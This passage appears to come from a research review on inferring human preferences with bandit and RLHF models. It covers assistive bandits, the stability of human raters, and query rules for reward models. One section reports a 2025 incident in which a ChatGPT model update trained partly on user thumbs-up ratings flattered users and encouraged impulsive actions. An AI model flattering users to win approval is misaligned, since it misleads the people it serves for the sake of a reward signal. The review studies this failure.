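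The decoding works only if the person applies the rule every time, to whatever the robot pulled. If they wrongly stay or switch in one round out of five, their feedback is as reliable as that of a teacher who is right 80% of the time. Rewards must also be yes-or-no, because a person stays whether they enjoy a lunch slightly or enormously, and the robot can't tell the difference.

Chan and colleagues also prove a minimum for how much any person has to convey. If the robot pulls the wrong one of N equally promising arms with a probability of at most f, the person's suggestions must contain at least

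(1 − f) · log₂ N − 1

bits of information about which arm is best (one bit is 0.693 nats). With four arms and a 10% error rate, this is 0.8 bits. With two arms it is never above zero, so the bound is uninformative there. It does show that the robot can't just follow its best guess from the start. The person can convey only what they have experienced, so the robot has to make sure that they try every arm often enough.

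### The experiments

The main experiments used four arms, 50 rounds and Beta(1, 1) priors. For each learning rule, Chan and colleagues trained a neural network with memory to act as the robot. In each round, the network received the last arm it had pulled and the person's new suggestion. Training took about 500,000 simulated games per learning rule. The rewards were available to the training algorithm but not to the network during play. The tests covered 100,000 games.

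With the robot's help, the win-stay person had an average regret of 3.5, compared with 3.2 for the best unassisted rule. Choosing arms at random would give a regret of 15. Chan and colleagues attribute the 0.3 gap to imperfect training, since in theory the person and robot together can do as well as any learner.

They then paired each robot with every kind of person. In the next table, the rows show how the person really behaved and the columns show how the robot assumed they behaved. Each number is the change in reward over 50 rounds compared with having no robot.

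| Actual person | Mostly greedy | Win-stay | Thompson | Credible limit | Gittins | Already knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly greedy | 2.13 | −0.60 | −2.18 | −2.20 | −0.11 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay | 0.94 | 3.75 | 0.80 | 0.10 | −2.21 | −1.97 |
| Thompson | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.44 | −1.53 | −0.19 |
| Credible limit | 1.76 | −1.19 | 2.51 | 2.43 | 0.74 | 1.28 |
| Gittins | −1.09 | −0.28 | −0.77 | −0.85 | −0.71 | −1.50 |
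| Already knows | 0.24 | 1.17 | 1.24 | 1.28 | −3.09 | 1.46 |

A robot that assumed the person already knew what they liked made four of the five learners worse off. The win-stay learner's regret rose from about 7.3 without a robot to 9.2 with this one.

But assuming the wrong kind of learning was also risky, and did harm in 11 of the 20 possible combinations. The mostly greedy person benefited only from the robot trained for them. That robot was the safest choice, since it helped everyone except the Gittins person and never needed the exact rule. This may be luck, because the test included only five learners.

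Some of the numbers reflect the training method more than the problem. A robot can always avoid doing harm by copying the person's suggestions, so the loss of 0.71 for the Gittins person with the correct robot must come from imperfect training. Training worked well for the informed person, who picks at random in 10% of rounds and so loses 1.5 over 50 rounds. The correct robot recovered 1.46 of this.

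Chan and colleagues also tested whether people who convey more information are easier to help. They added more and less random versions of the mostly greedy and Thompson rules, and measured how much information the first five suggestions contained about the best arm. The less random versions tended to be easier to assist. The correlation between the amount of information and the pair's regret was −0.82. It comes from about a dozen rules, most of them variants of the same two, so it supports the theory but wouldn't reliably predict how easy a new kind of learner would be to help.

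The results changed somewhat when the person could pull arms rather than only suggest them. In one variant, the person and the robot took turns. In another, the robot decided in each round whether to pull an arm itself or let the person choose. Win-stay, lose-shift lost much of its advantage because its random switches now determined some of the pulls. In the second variant, the trained robot typically pulled all the arms evenly at first so that the person could form an opinion, then let the person choose for a while, and finally pulled the arm the person seemed to prefer. A robot trained for a person who already knew what they liked skipped the first stage.

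### Limits on what choices can reveal

Later work on the inverse bandit has shown that a learner who quickly abandons bad arms reveals little about how bad they were. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) prove in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* that if a learner pulls an arm n times on average, no observer can guarantee an average error below about 1/(16√n) when estimating that arm's value.

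How much an observer can learn depends on the person's learning rule as well as the number of pulls. An explore-then-commit learner reveals which arm came out best, but not how much the arms differ. A person who drops each arm as soon as it looks clearly worse reveals much more, because they drop a terrible arm early and a slightly inferior one late. Guo and colleagues give methods that use this timing, but the observer has to know the person's rule.

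*Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2021) calculates how many more recommendations a system needs when it sees users' decisions instead of their rewards. The user in the model accepts an item unless another is clearly better in their own experience. To find the best item with an error probability of δ, the system needs on the order of 1/δ recommendations, compared with log(1/δ) if it saw the rewards. Reducing the error from 5% to 0.5% therefore takes ten times as many recommendations with decisions alone, but only about 1.8 times as many with rewards. Because users sometimes reject a good item after a few bad experiences, the system has to collect many acceptances before it can trust a rejection.

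In *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026) try to recover what the learner currently believes about the arms, which may differ from the arms' true values. Their observer needs only an approximate model of the learning rule and estimates of how likely the learner is to choose each arm. This works while the learner is still exploring. Once the learner has nearly settled on one arm, very different beliefs lead to almost the same behaviour. For example, someone who picks their favourite 99% of the time has a 61% chance of picking it in every one of 50 rounds, and someone who picks it 99.9% of the time has a 95% chance, so an observer often can't tell them apart after 50 rounds.

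The method is still a long way from use with people. In one set of simulations, the observer estimated the probabilities from batches of 500 to 2,000 choices, during which the learner's beliefs stayed the same. A real person would change their mind about some of the options over that many choices.

### Risk-averse people and real ones

The assistive bandit accounts for people who are still learning what they like, which the other three views do not, and the lunch example shows that ignoring this learning can cause permanent losses. Its weakness is practical. Chan and colleagues used only simulated people, and they trained each robot on the exact learning rule of the person it was supposed to help. They list the use of simulated people as a significant limitation and note that nobody has access to a real person's learning rule.

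Chan was harsher in a later review, *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper* (2026), calling the counting robot's failure the main result and the value of informative suggestions "pretty obvious". Chan also conceded that the setting may be too simple to be interesting, that even a toy application with human data would have made the paper much stronger, and that training a network by brute force left open how to build learning into a practical algorithm.

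*Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (Koller, Patten and Vincze, 2021) made the simulated person somewhat more realistic. Following prospect theory, a psychological account of decisions under risk, the person weighs losses more heavily than gains and overestimates small probabilities. The robot sees what kind of reward the person received but not how much they value it. It looks for values that would explain the person's past choices, corrects for the bias and pulls the arm that then looks best.

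The experiment had 300 trials of 300 rounds, with two arms. When the riskier arm was better, the biased person earned 81.98 alone and 84.12 with the robot, while an unbiased learner earned 100.44. The robot closed only 12% of the gap, and the improvement just missed statistical significance (p = 0.058). When the safer arm was better, the robot reduced the person's earnings from 161.41 to 159.18, because their caution had been an advantage. These are weak results for a robot that knew all the parameters of the person's bias. The method also treats risk aversion as an error, so it would override someone who really prefers a safe, modest reward.

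Experiments with real participants have tested related ideas, though not the assistive bandit itself. An earlier study, *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Pandya, Huang and colleagues, 2018), reversed the roles, with a program suggesting one of six arms and the person deciding. The 52 participants played 30 rounds with each of four programs. Two of the programs had almost the same regret when they played alone, 22 and 23, but people's regret was about 6 points lower with the first than with the second. A much weaker program, which had a regret of 36 alone, helped people about as much as the second. This supports Chan and colleagues' claim that the better learner isn't always the better partner. People switched to the program's suggestion only about 4% of the time, so the programs seem to have helped mainly by influencing later choices.

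*Partner-Aware Algorithms in Decentralized Cooperative Bandit Teams* (Bıyık, Lalitha and colleagues, 2021) is closer to the original problem, because the person in its studies saw more of the rewards than the machine did. In one study, 58 participants stacked burgers with a robot. The person chose one layer and the robot chose the next, neither knowing the other's choice. The robot detected only half of the satisfied customers and counted the rest as dissatisfied. One version of the robot acted as if the person would go along with its plan. The other predicted the person's choice from their recent ones and chose the layer that best matched it. Average regret over 20 burgers was 3.6 with the first version and 2.7 with the second.

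In a longer online study, 24 people played 50 simulated casinos, each for 1,000 rounds. The person chose the row of a two-by-two grid of slot machines, and the program, which saw only 40% of the wins, chose the column. Regret was lower with the predicting program for 23 of the 24 participants, and the difference was statistically significant for 14 of them. They also won about 6% more coins.

These studies are good evidence that modeling a human partner helps. But the machine predicted only what people would do next, not what they had learned, and it had some rewards of its own to learn from. Neither study tested whether a robot can work out a real person's rewards from their choices alone, as decoding in the assistive bandit requires.

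## Do people's answers fit the assumptions?

Depending on the model, the agent assumes that a person's chance of saying yes stays fixed, that everyone giving feedback wants the same thing, that mistakes follow a known pattern, that people learn by a known rule, or that people's approval reflects what is good for them. Experiments with people support some of these assumptions much better than others.

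### How people play bandit games

A robot that assists a learner needs a good guess about how the person learns. In *A Bayesian analysis of human decision-making on bandit problems*, Steyvers, Lee and Wagenmakers (2008) had 451 people play 20 games each, with four arms and 15 rounds per game. The researchers drew the arms' success rates from a Beta(2, 2) distribution. The screen showed each arm's past successes and failures, so players didn't have to remember them.

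Steyvers and colleagues compared each person's choices with four rules:

- guessing at random;
- win-stay, lose-shift, which uses only the last outcome;
- picking the arm with the highest (s + 1)/(s + f + 2), where s and f are its successes and failures, which is what a greedy agent with a uniform prior does;
- the optimal plan for 15 rounds, with a Beta prior that could differ from person to person.

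Win-stay, lose-shift best described about half the participants, even though they could see the full record. The rest split fairly evenly between the greedy rule and the optimal plan, and very few guessed. Even the people whose choices best fitted the optimal plan had widely different priors. Average rewards were between those of random and optimal play and overlapped considerably with both.

In simulations, the method identified the correct rule at least 98% of the time. But it can only choose among these four rules, so it mislabels anyone who follows a different one. Valentin, Kleinegesse and colleagues (2023) propose looser versions in *Designing Optimal Behavioral Experiments Using Machine Learning*. In one, a person repeats a winning choice but uses Thompson sampling after a loss. In another, a person tends to repeat or avoid the last choice whatever its outcome, which would mislead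 a robot that treats every repeated choice as a sign of success. To find the rule that fits each player, Valentin and colleagues use two 30-round games with success rates selected by computer. A robot could run a similar test before helping someone.

Chan and colleagues' simulations give a rough estimate of how much an assistive robot would help this mixture of people. Suppose half the people follow win-stay, lose-shift, a quarter are mostly greedy and a quarter follow the Gittins index. A robot that assumes win-stay, lose-shift would raise the average reward over 50 rounds by about 1.7, and one that assumes a mostly greedy person would raise it by 0.7. A robot that assumes people already know what they like would lower it by about 2.4. So the robot's assumptions about how people learn can be somewhat wrong and still be useful, as long as they include some learning.

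### Asking the same question again

The other three views treat the preference probability θ as fixed. Researchers can test this by asking the same person the same question more than once.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six pairs came up twice in every session, with the layout shuffled to make the repetition hard to notice. Depending on the pair, people departed from their own usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time. They were most consistent when nearly all the details favoured one patient. The true rates may be higher, because the analysis covers only the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

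Judgements of chatbot responses seem to be about as unstable as the hardest kidney choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs of responses a second time after three days. They preferred the same response in 68% of cases, with 74% agreement if they had first called one response much better and 59% if they had called it slightly better. If a person's θ is fixed, two independent answers differ with probability 2θ(1 − θ), so 68% agreement corresponds to someone who gives their usual answer 80% of the time. But with only 75 pairs, the true agreement could easily be from 57% to 79%, and some people may have moved to a tie instead of switching sides.

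Clear criteria help raters answer consistently. In *Soft Measures for Extracting Causal Collective Intelligence* (2024), raters who followed written rules for picking the winner of each comparison were 90.5% consistent with themselves.

The rate of changed answers determines how much an agent should learn from a single yes. Let r be the probability that a person's answer changes when the agent repeats the question. If people are as likely to lean one way as the other, the Beta prior that matches r is Beta(a, a) with

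a = r/(1 − 2r)

After one yes, the mean is (a + 1)/(2a + 1), which simplifies to 1 − r.

| Answers that change | Matching prior | Mean after one yes | Mean after two yeses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Beta(0.13, 0.13) | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 20% | Beta(0.33, 0.33) | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 32% | Beta(0.89, 0.89) | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| 33.3% | Beta(1, 1) | 0.67 | 0.75 |

A uniform prior implies that a third of answers will change when a question is repeated. That is close to the rate for chatbot responses but too high for most of the kidney choices, where an agent with a uniform prior would learn too little from each person's first answer. Otherwise, random variation in a person's answers doesn't harm the Beta update as long as θ stays fixed.

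Some of the change isn't random, however. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session, and the models' predictions agreed less as the time between sessions grew. Some participants simplified their approach and considered fewer details, while others changed unpredictably. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) reports on a single annotator who rated the same images twice, six months apart, and was stricter the second time, apparently through practice. Agreement between the two rounds was 0.54, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

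Systematic change of this kind is a problem for all the models, but agents in some of them can recover from it. An agent can give old answers less weight if it gets a new one after every pull, but not if it has stopped asking for them. The assistive model allows for changes in behaviour, but only as a result of the person learning about fixed tastes, so an agent using it would misread a real change of taste.

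### Wavering people and divided populations

Suppose 60% of answers to a question are yes. Si (2026) points out in *Is Complexity the Problem?* that everyone might say yes with probability 0.6, or 60% of people might always say yes and the rest always no. θ is each person's probability of saying yes in the first case, and the share of people who always say yes in the second.

If 60% of answers are yes, each person may be saying yes unpredictably 60% of the time, or 60% of people may always say yes while the rest always say no. The Beta update can't distinguish these cases if each answer comes from a new person. Any particular sequence of s yeses and f noes has probability 0.6ˢ · 0.4ᶠ in both cases, and it leaves the agent with the same posterior. But the best policy differs. If everyone wavers, an agent can satisfy people at most 60% of the time, whereas in a divided population it can satisfy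 everyone by learning what each person wants.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that no method can separate the two cases using anonymous yes-or-no answers alone. Repeated questions can. In terms of θ, their result is

disagreement between two people − disagreement between one person's two answers = 2 × the variance of θ across people

In Si's example, two different people disagree 48% of the time, whether everyone wavers or the population is divided. Two answers from the same person also differ 48% of the time if everyone wavers, but never if the population is divided.

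*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports data that allow this comparison. The study recruited 82 people for up to ten sessions of kidney-allocation choices, with some pairs repeated twice per session. On one pair, the average person gave their own usual answer 86.4% of the time, even though the answers overall split almost evenly, 52.9% to 47.1%. Two people would disagree on this pair about 50% of the time, while the mean and spread of the individual figures imply that one person's two answers differ only about 20% of the time. By the formula, the variance of θ across people is about 0.15, out of a possible 0.25, so stable differences between people account for about 60% of the variation in the answers.

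This makes repeated answers from the same person a poor guide to the population. If a share c of the variation comes from stable differences between people, k answers from one person give only as much information as k/(1 + (k − 1)c) answers from different people. With c = 0.6, twenty answers from one person count as about 1.6. If 82 people each answered twenty times, an agent that treated all 1,640 answers as independent would calculate a standard deviation of 0.012 for its estimate, when the correct figure is about 0.043.

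Wavering may matter more in ordinary chatbot comparisons. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people judge pairs from a widely used set of comparisons, and they agreed with the existing labels only 56% of the time. The set's creators had reported 63% agreement between researchers and annotators. If people agree with themselves about 68% of the time, as in the three-day test, stable differences between people explain only a modest part of this disagreement. The figures come from different data sets, so this is only a hint. For a language task, however, *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) found that particular pairs of annotators consistently agreed or disagreed, and concluded that their disagreement was systematic. Raters can also agree closely, as in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), where nine people's ratings of 300 responses had an average correlation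 of 0.967.

A split can also come from people who have no preference. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* examines whether indifference explains some of the variation in people's repeated choices. Participants in the memory study called the two responses about the same in 148 of 821 judgements, or 18%. A forced choice would have turned these ties into yeses and noes. Saravanan and colleagues show that the agent needs to offer a "no preference" option to measure this group, since repeated questions can't separate indifferent people from those who waver for other reasons. The two-unknown model has no such option, so it can't distinguish a group of indifferent people from the couple who disagreed about snow.

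Divided populations also cause trouble for models that give each option a single strength. In an experiment that Si reanalysed, people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over Fruit Snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over Fruit Snacks 61% of the time. From the first two figures, the Bradley–Terry model predicts 88% for the third. Si shows that a population in which nobody ever wavers can produce all three figures exactly:

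| Share of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | KitKat | M&M's | Fruit Snacks |
| 3% | KitKat | Fruit Snacks | M&M's |
| 23% | Fruit Snacks | KitKat | M&M's |
| 16% | Fruit Snacks | M&M's | KitKat |

Differences between people also explained the results well for both experiments in Si's paper, without the assumption that some pairs are harder to compare than others.

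The method with a separate posterior for each pair still works here if the goal is to please the average person. The two-unknown model also works if each question goes to a random member of the group. The standard reward model for language models, which Liu and colleagues describe as inferring one hidden reward for each response, has the same difficulty as other single-strength models. The teacher models do worst because they assume shared values.

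### Do mistakes follow the expected pattern?

Models of unreliable teachers also require an estimate of how often people make mistakes. Many researchers set the teacher's rationality parameter to 1. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested whether estimating this parameter separately for each kind of feedback works better. Their robot learned which coloured squares of a grid a person valued. The person could demonstrate a route, compare two routes or stop the robot partway along one.

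To estimate rationality, Ghosal and colleagues gave simulated people four known goals and collected five pieces of feedback for each. The robot then used the fitted value to learn an unknown goal. When the feedback was very noisy, the robot made much better choices with the fitted value than with a default of 1, and did nearly as well as with the true value. Fitting also helped when simulated people were short-sighted or paid too much attention to extreme rewards, but not when they were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen.

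Assuming too much rationality did more harm than assuming too little. Suppose one route is better by 1 and the person picks the other by mistake. The robot's odds that the chosen route is better by 1, rather than worse by 1, rise by a factor of 2.7 if it assumes a rationality of 1, and by a factor of 22,000 if it assumes 10. A robot that assumes too low a value learns more slowly from correct answers, but it doesn't become as confident after a mistake.

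Guessing a low rationality is less safe when the robot also chooses which kind of feedback to request. In one simulation, comparisons had a rationality of 10 and demonstrations 0.1. Using the correct values to choose questions was particularly important there, because a robot that assumes 1 for both doesn't account for comparisons being far more reliable.

Seven people each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five goals. The controls for the demonstrations were deliberately slippery. Fitting rationality improved learning from demonstrations but made no difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was largest when the robot could choose between demonstrations and comparisons. The sample was very small. Because the researchers told participants what to value, the study measured how well people carry out a known goal and provides little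 evidence about people who are unsure what they want.

Later studies support one part of the logistic error model. Keswani and colleagues found that people changed their answers more often when their other choices implied that the two patients were close in priority. In the memory study, "slightly better" judgements were less consistent, which fits the same pattern.

Other errors fit the assumptions less well. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found an annotator who had rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. Another gave harm ratings of 100 and 0 to two requests that differed mainly in wording, both for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. In 17% of 281 cases where one person had rated two equivalent requests, the ratings differed by more than 30 points. If wording affects ratings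 this much, an agent that rephrases a question is partly asking about a different θ.

Ghafouri and colleagues also found that the more consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average, and that removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. They take this as evidence of systematic bias. The rating scale could explain part of the link between consistency and higher ratings, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. In that case, removing inconsistent annotators would favour harsh ones without making the verdicts more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a trained model.

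Only teacher models with separate error rates for yes and no can represent a bias towards one answer. Models that treat feedback as the reward avoid the question of bias, because they don't count any answer as mistaken.

Consistent answers aren't necessarily reliable either. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) repeats 20 scenarios and gives more weight to participants whose selections change less, which reduces the influence of people who answer carelessly. But Ghafouri and colleagues note that someone who always takes "helpful" to mean informative, when the researchers meant emotionally supportive, will pass every consistency test.

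Asking people to confirm their answers doesn't solve the problem. In Boerstler and colleagues' second study, participants had to confirm each choice and went back to change it less than 2% of the time, although they often answered differently on a later occasion. Wu asked participants to explain why they preferred a response, but sometimes secretly showed them the one they had rejected. They failed to notice 91% of 200 swaps. A person's willingness to defend an answer is therefore weak evidence that they gave it, though this doesn't prove that their original choices were arbitrary.

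### When users approved of flattery

Even people who answer consistently and without mistakes may approve of something that is bad for them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a large-scale case. On April 24, 2025, the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it four days later.

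The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. It also notes that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable responses. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It did not publish a test that isolates the effect of the ratings, so they probably contributed but have not been proven to be the sole cause.

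In an invented example, a candid response scores 0.8 on the main signal and gets a thumbs-up 60% of the time, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and gets a thumbs-up 70% of the time. If ratings have 70% of the total weight, the candid response wins by 0.66 to 0.64. If they have 80%, the flattering response wins by the same margin. A moderate change in the balance between signals can therefore reverse the model's behaviour, even though users' tastes haven't changed.

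OpenAI's checks before the release didn't catch the problem. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. But the trial relied on thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it partly repeated the measurement that had helped to cause the problem. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

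Treating feedback as the reward does not protect against this problem, just as it did not with the robot in the shopping mall. Inferring preferences from behaviour might not have helped either, since the usage data contained no clear sign of the problem.

The two-unknown model may have an advantage because its questions are separate from its actions. An agent could ask someone in advance whether they want to hear about flaws in their plans, instead of asking whether they enjoyed a particular reply. This helps only if people answer the general question more wisely than they rate individual responses. The teacher models could use the experts' opinions but might wrongly discount them. If most users approve and a few testers object, a model that assumes shared values and estimates reliability from agreement will rate the testers as less reliable.

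## Do the query rules carry over to language models?

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two responses to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Like the queries in the earlier rules, each comparison gives a yes-or-no answer and takes up someone's time, but the same question almost never comes up twice.

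In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained on 200,000 different prompts. An agent with a separate Beta distribution for each pair of responses would end up with 200,000 posteriors, each based on one answer. Its belief about the next pair would still be the prior, Beta(1, 1). The regret bounds for separate arms wouldn't help either, because they grow with the number of arms, and every round adds new ones.

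### Where Beta counts still work

Counts remain useful when an agent can try the same thing many times. In *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents* (2026), the arms are different instructions for a language model, and the agent can test each one on many questions. The agent holds a Beta belief about each instruction's success rate and, after at most 400 trials, selects the instruction with the highest posterior mean. *Duel-Evolve* describes a similar method, Prompt Duel Optimizer, which also keeps independent Beta posteriors but has a language model compare the results.

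Beta counts also help with training on mathematics problems, where a program can check the answers. In one common method, the model attempts each problem several times and learns from the difference between its successes and failures, so it learns nothing if every attempt has the same result. Eight attempts at a problem that the model solves half the time give mixed results in 99% of cases, compared with 8% for a problem that it solves 99% of the time. *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* (2025) therefore treats each problem as an arm with a Beta prior on its success rate, and uses the posterior to pick informative problems without spending computation on trial attempts.

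Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight-Anchored Policy Optimization*, use a Beta posterior to decide when the model needs help. They start from Beta(1, 1) for each problem. After S successes in eight attempts, the posterior mean is

(1 + S)/10

The mean is 0.1 with no successes and 0.2 with one. The threshold for help starts at 0.15, so the training program helps only when all eight attempts fail, by replacing the worst attempt with a correct solution from another source. During training the threshold falls to 0.05, below the lowest possible mean, so the help stops. Adding this procedure to three existing training methods raised the average accuracy of each on six mathematics benchmarks, by up to 4.5 points.

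The Beta distribution adds little here, because Wu and colleagues prove that comparing its mean with a threshold is equivalent to counting successes. They also restart the counts for each new group of attempts. This avoids relying on results from an earlier, weaker version of the model, but the belief doesn't accumulate from one group to the next. The outcomes come from an answer checker, so the method learns nothing about what people prefer.

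### One belief for all responses

To learn about one response from another, the agent needs a description that covers both. A language model already turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers, called features. Liu and colleagues list models with between 768 and 12,288 of them. A simple reward model gives each feature a weight and scores a response by the weighted sum. If w is the list of weights and d is the difference between two responses' features, a person prefers the first response with probability

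1 / (1 + exp(−w · d))

This is the same logistic choice model, but a formula now gives the value of each response, including responses nobody has judged.

Suppose the weight on a single feature, such as how directly a response answers the question, has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1. If two responses differ by 1 on this feature and a person prefers the more direct one, the most probable weight rises from 0 to 0.40. The model then gives the more direct response in any new pair a 60% chance of winning if the difference is the same, and 55% if it is half as large. Separate Beta counts would have left both chances at 50%.

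Mistakes spread in the same way. If the preferred responses in the first few comparisons happen to be longer, the model may start to favour longer responses everywhere.

The agent also needs a measure of uncertainty about the weights, but their exact posterior has no simple form. The Laplace approximation replaces it with a normal distribution centred on the most probable weights. The variance is the inverse of the log-posterior's curvature at its peak, so a sharper peak means less uncertainty. In the example, the prior contributes 1 to the curvature and the answer adds 0.24, so the standard deviation falls from 1 to 1/√1.24, or about 0.90.

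With several features, the curvature is a matrix, and each answer adds

p(1 − p) · d dᵀ

Here p is the predicted probability of a yes, and d dᵀ is the table of products of every two entries of d. This matrix plays the role of a + b in the Beta model, but the answers no longer count equally. For the same d, a comparison with even predicted odds adds 25 times as much as one with predicted odds of 99 to 1. An answer gives no direct information about features that the two responses share.

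The matrix has a row and a column for every weight, so it becomes too large as the model grows. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, calculate it only for the last layer of the reward model, which has about 512 weights. That matrix has about 262,000 entries, while one for all 70 million parameters of their base model would have about 5 × 10¹⁵. Their method therefore accounts for uncertainty in only about 512 of the roughly 6 million parameters they trained and treats the rest as certain.

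*ActiveUltraFeedback* avoids the matrix by using an ensemble. It trains several small networks on top of the same frozen language model, and uses their average as the score and their spread as the uncertainty. But networks that share the same features can also share the same errors, so their scores may agree even on a response that none of them can score reliably. Liu and colleagues consider valid uncertainty measures for reward models a largely open problem, especially when earlier answers determine the next questions and annotators differ.

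### Query rules without a price

Thompson sampling needs only a belief to draw from, so it works with either approximation. Cercola and colleagues have the language model generate several responses, then they draw a score for each from the Laplace posterior. The response with the highest score is the first candidate. They choose the second using a weighted mix of two criteria, one that favours strong responses and one that favours pairs whose outcome probability is most uncertain.

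The experiment used a model with 70 million parameters and another reward model in place of the human annotator. The baseline compared two randomly generated responses. After 1,400 comparisons, the reward model trained with the best mix predicted 59.7% of choices correctly, against 56.1% for the baseline, averaged over three runs. In a single run with 3,500 comparisons, the figures were 63.5% and 54.9%.

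Every mix tested beat the baseline in both experiments, so the result doesn't depend on one lucky setting. But the baseline did worse in the larger experiment than in the smaller one, which suggests a good deal of random variation. Guessing would have scored 50%. The experiments measured only how well the reward model predicted choices, not whether the language model's responses improved.

The earlier models reduced the agent's reward each time it asked a question. Cercola and colleagues instead fix the number of questions in advance, as do the other researchers discussed here who compare query rules under a labelling budget. Their agents decide what to ask, but not whether another answer is worth asking for.

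The two-unknown model also reduces to one unknown, the preference, because a developer can see a language model's response before anyone judges it. A travel agent can't know in advance whether it will snow. Tasks with several steps still have both unknowns, because the language model can't predict how its surroundings will react.

*Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, AISTATS 2026) studies this case. The agent keeps posteriors over both the reward and the behaviour of the environment. It starts with old comparisons, possibly from a less competent rater, and then asks for new comparisons between whole sequences of actions. Its query rule is related to Thompson sampling and is designed to find the best option.

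They prove a bound on simple regret, which is how far the final policy falls short of the best one. Poor choices along the way don't count, so this measure suits a developer who can experiment before release. In simulations and image generation, a faster approximation did better than existing methods.

### What the regret bounds assume

Qi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Information-Directed Sampling*, prove that their RLHF algorithm's regret grows no faster than √T, up to logarithmic factors. The algorithm maximises expected reward plus a weighted bonus for information, whereas the IDS rule described earlier minimises a ratio. Setting the weight requires knowing T. In each round, a person compares the learned policy's response with one from a fixed baseline policy. Regret counts only the learned policy's response and includes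 no penalty for asking.

The theorem assumes that the prior is correct, that everyone's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model with the same rewards, and that T is large enough. It also makes the strong assumption that the agent's belief eventually converges on the truth, when whether feedback leads to the right belief is much of what a developer wants to know.

For a finite problem, the bound grows with the square root of the number of states times the number of actions. If a state is the text so far and each token (a word or part of a word) has 50,000 possible values, there are about 10⁴⁷ states after ten tokens. The version of the bound for fixed features is more useful. For single responses with F features, its main term after T comparisons is 2√(FT) times a factor that depends on the complexity of the model class. With 4,096 features, a typical number for a model with 7 billion parameters,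 2√(FT) alone exceeds the largest possible regret until about 16,000 comparisons.

*Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (Feng and Fu, 2025) replaces the linear formula with a general class of functions. In each round, the agent draws a function from the posterior and follows the best policy under that function. A person compares the result with the result of the previous round's policy. Regret counts both policies and again grows like √T, apart from factors for the length of the task and the complexity of the class.

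This result requires the class to contain the true function and to stay closed under the algorithm's calculations. The agent must also draw from the exact posterior and find the best policy for any function it draws. Feng and Fu acknowledge that enlarging even a finite class to meet the closure condition can make the bound linear in T. They also note that approximate posteriors can perform about as well in practice, but without a guarantee. Their theorem therefore doesn't cover the Laplace and ensemble methods that people can run.

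### Active questions against random ones

Asghari, Van Roy and colleagues at Google DeepMind report the largest reduction in feedback. They trained a model with 9 billion parameters and simulated the human choices with a larger reward model that had learned from real feedback. Their algorithm needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match ordinary offline RLHF with 200,000. They extrapolate that with a million choices it would match offline training on a billion.

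Some of the tenfold saving comes from frequent updating, not from the choice of questions. The offline method collects all its comparisons from the original model before training, while Asghari and colleagues update both the reward model and the language model after every 64 choices. They report that a plain online method, which updates just as often but asks about two of sixteen responses picked at random, also beats offline training. The effect of the questions alone is therefore the improvement over this plain online method.

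*ActiveUltraFeedback* compares query rules directly. For each prompt, the rule picks two responses from a pool written by 30 models, and a language model judges them. The next table shows the improvement in a fine-tuned model's average score on four benchmarks (initially 0.506) and in a reward model's score on a separate benchmark (initially 0.290).

| Query rule | Pair it selects | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
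|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two responses | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two responses with high draws | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| InfoMax | The pair with the most uncertain outcome probability | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | One response with a high draw and one with a low draw | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | The pair with the largest plausible gap in quality | +0.120 | +0.339 |
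| DeltaQwen | One response from a large model and one from a small model | +0.137 | +0.100 |

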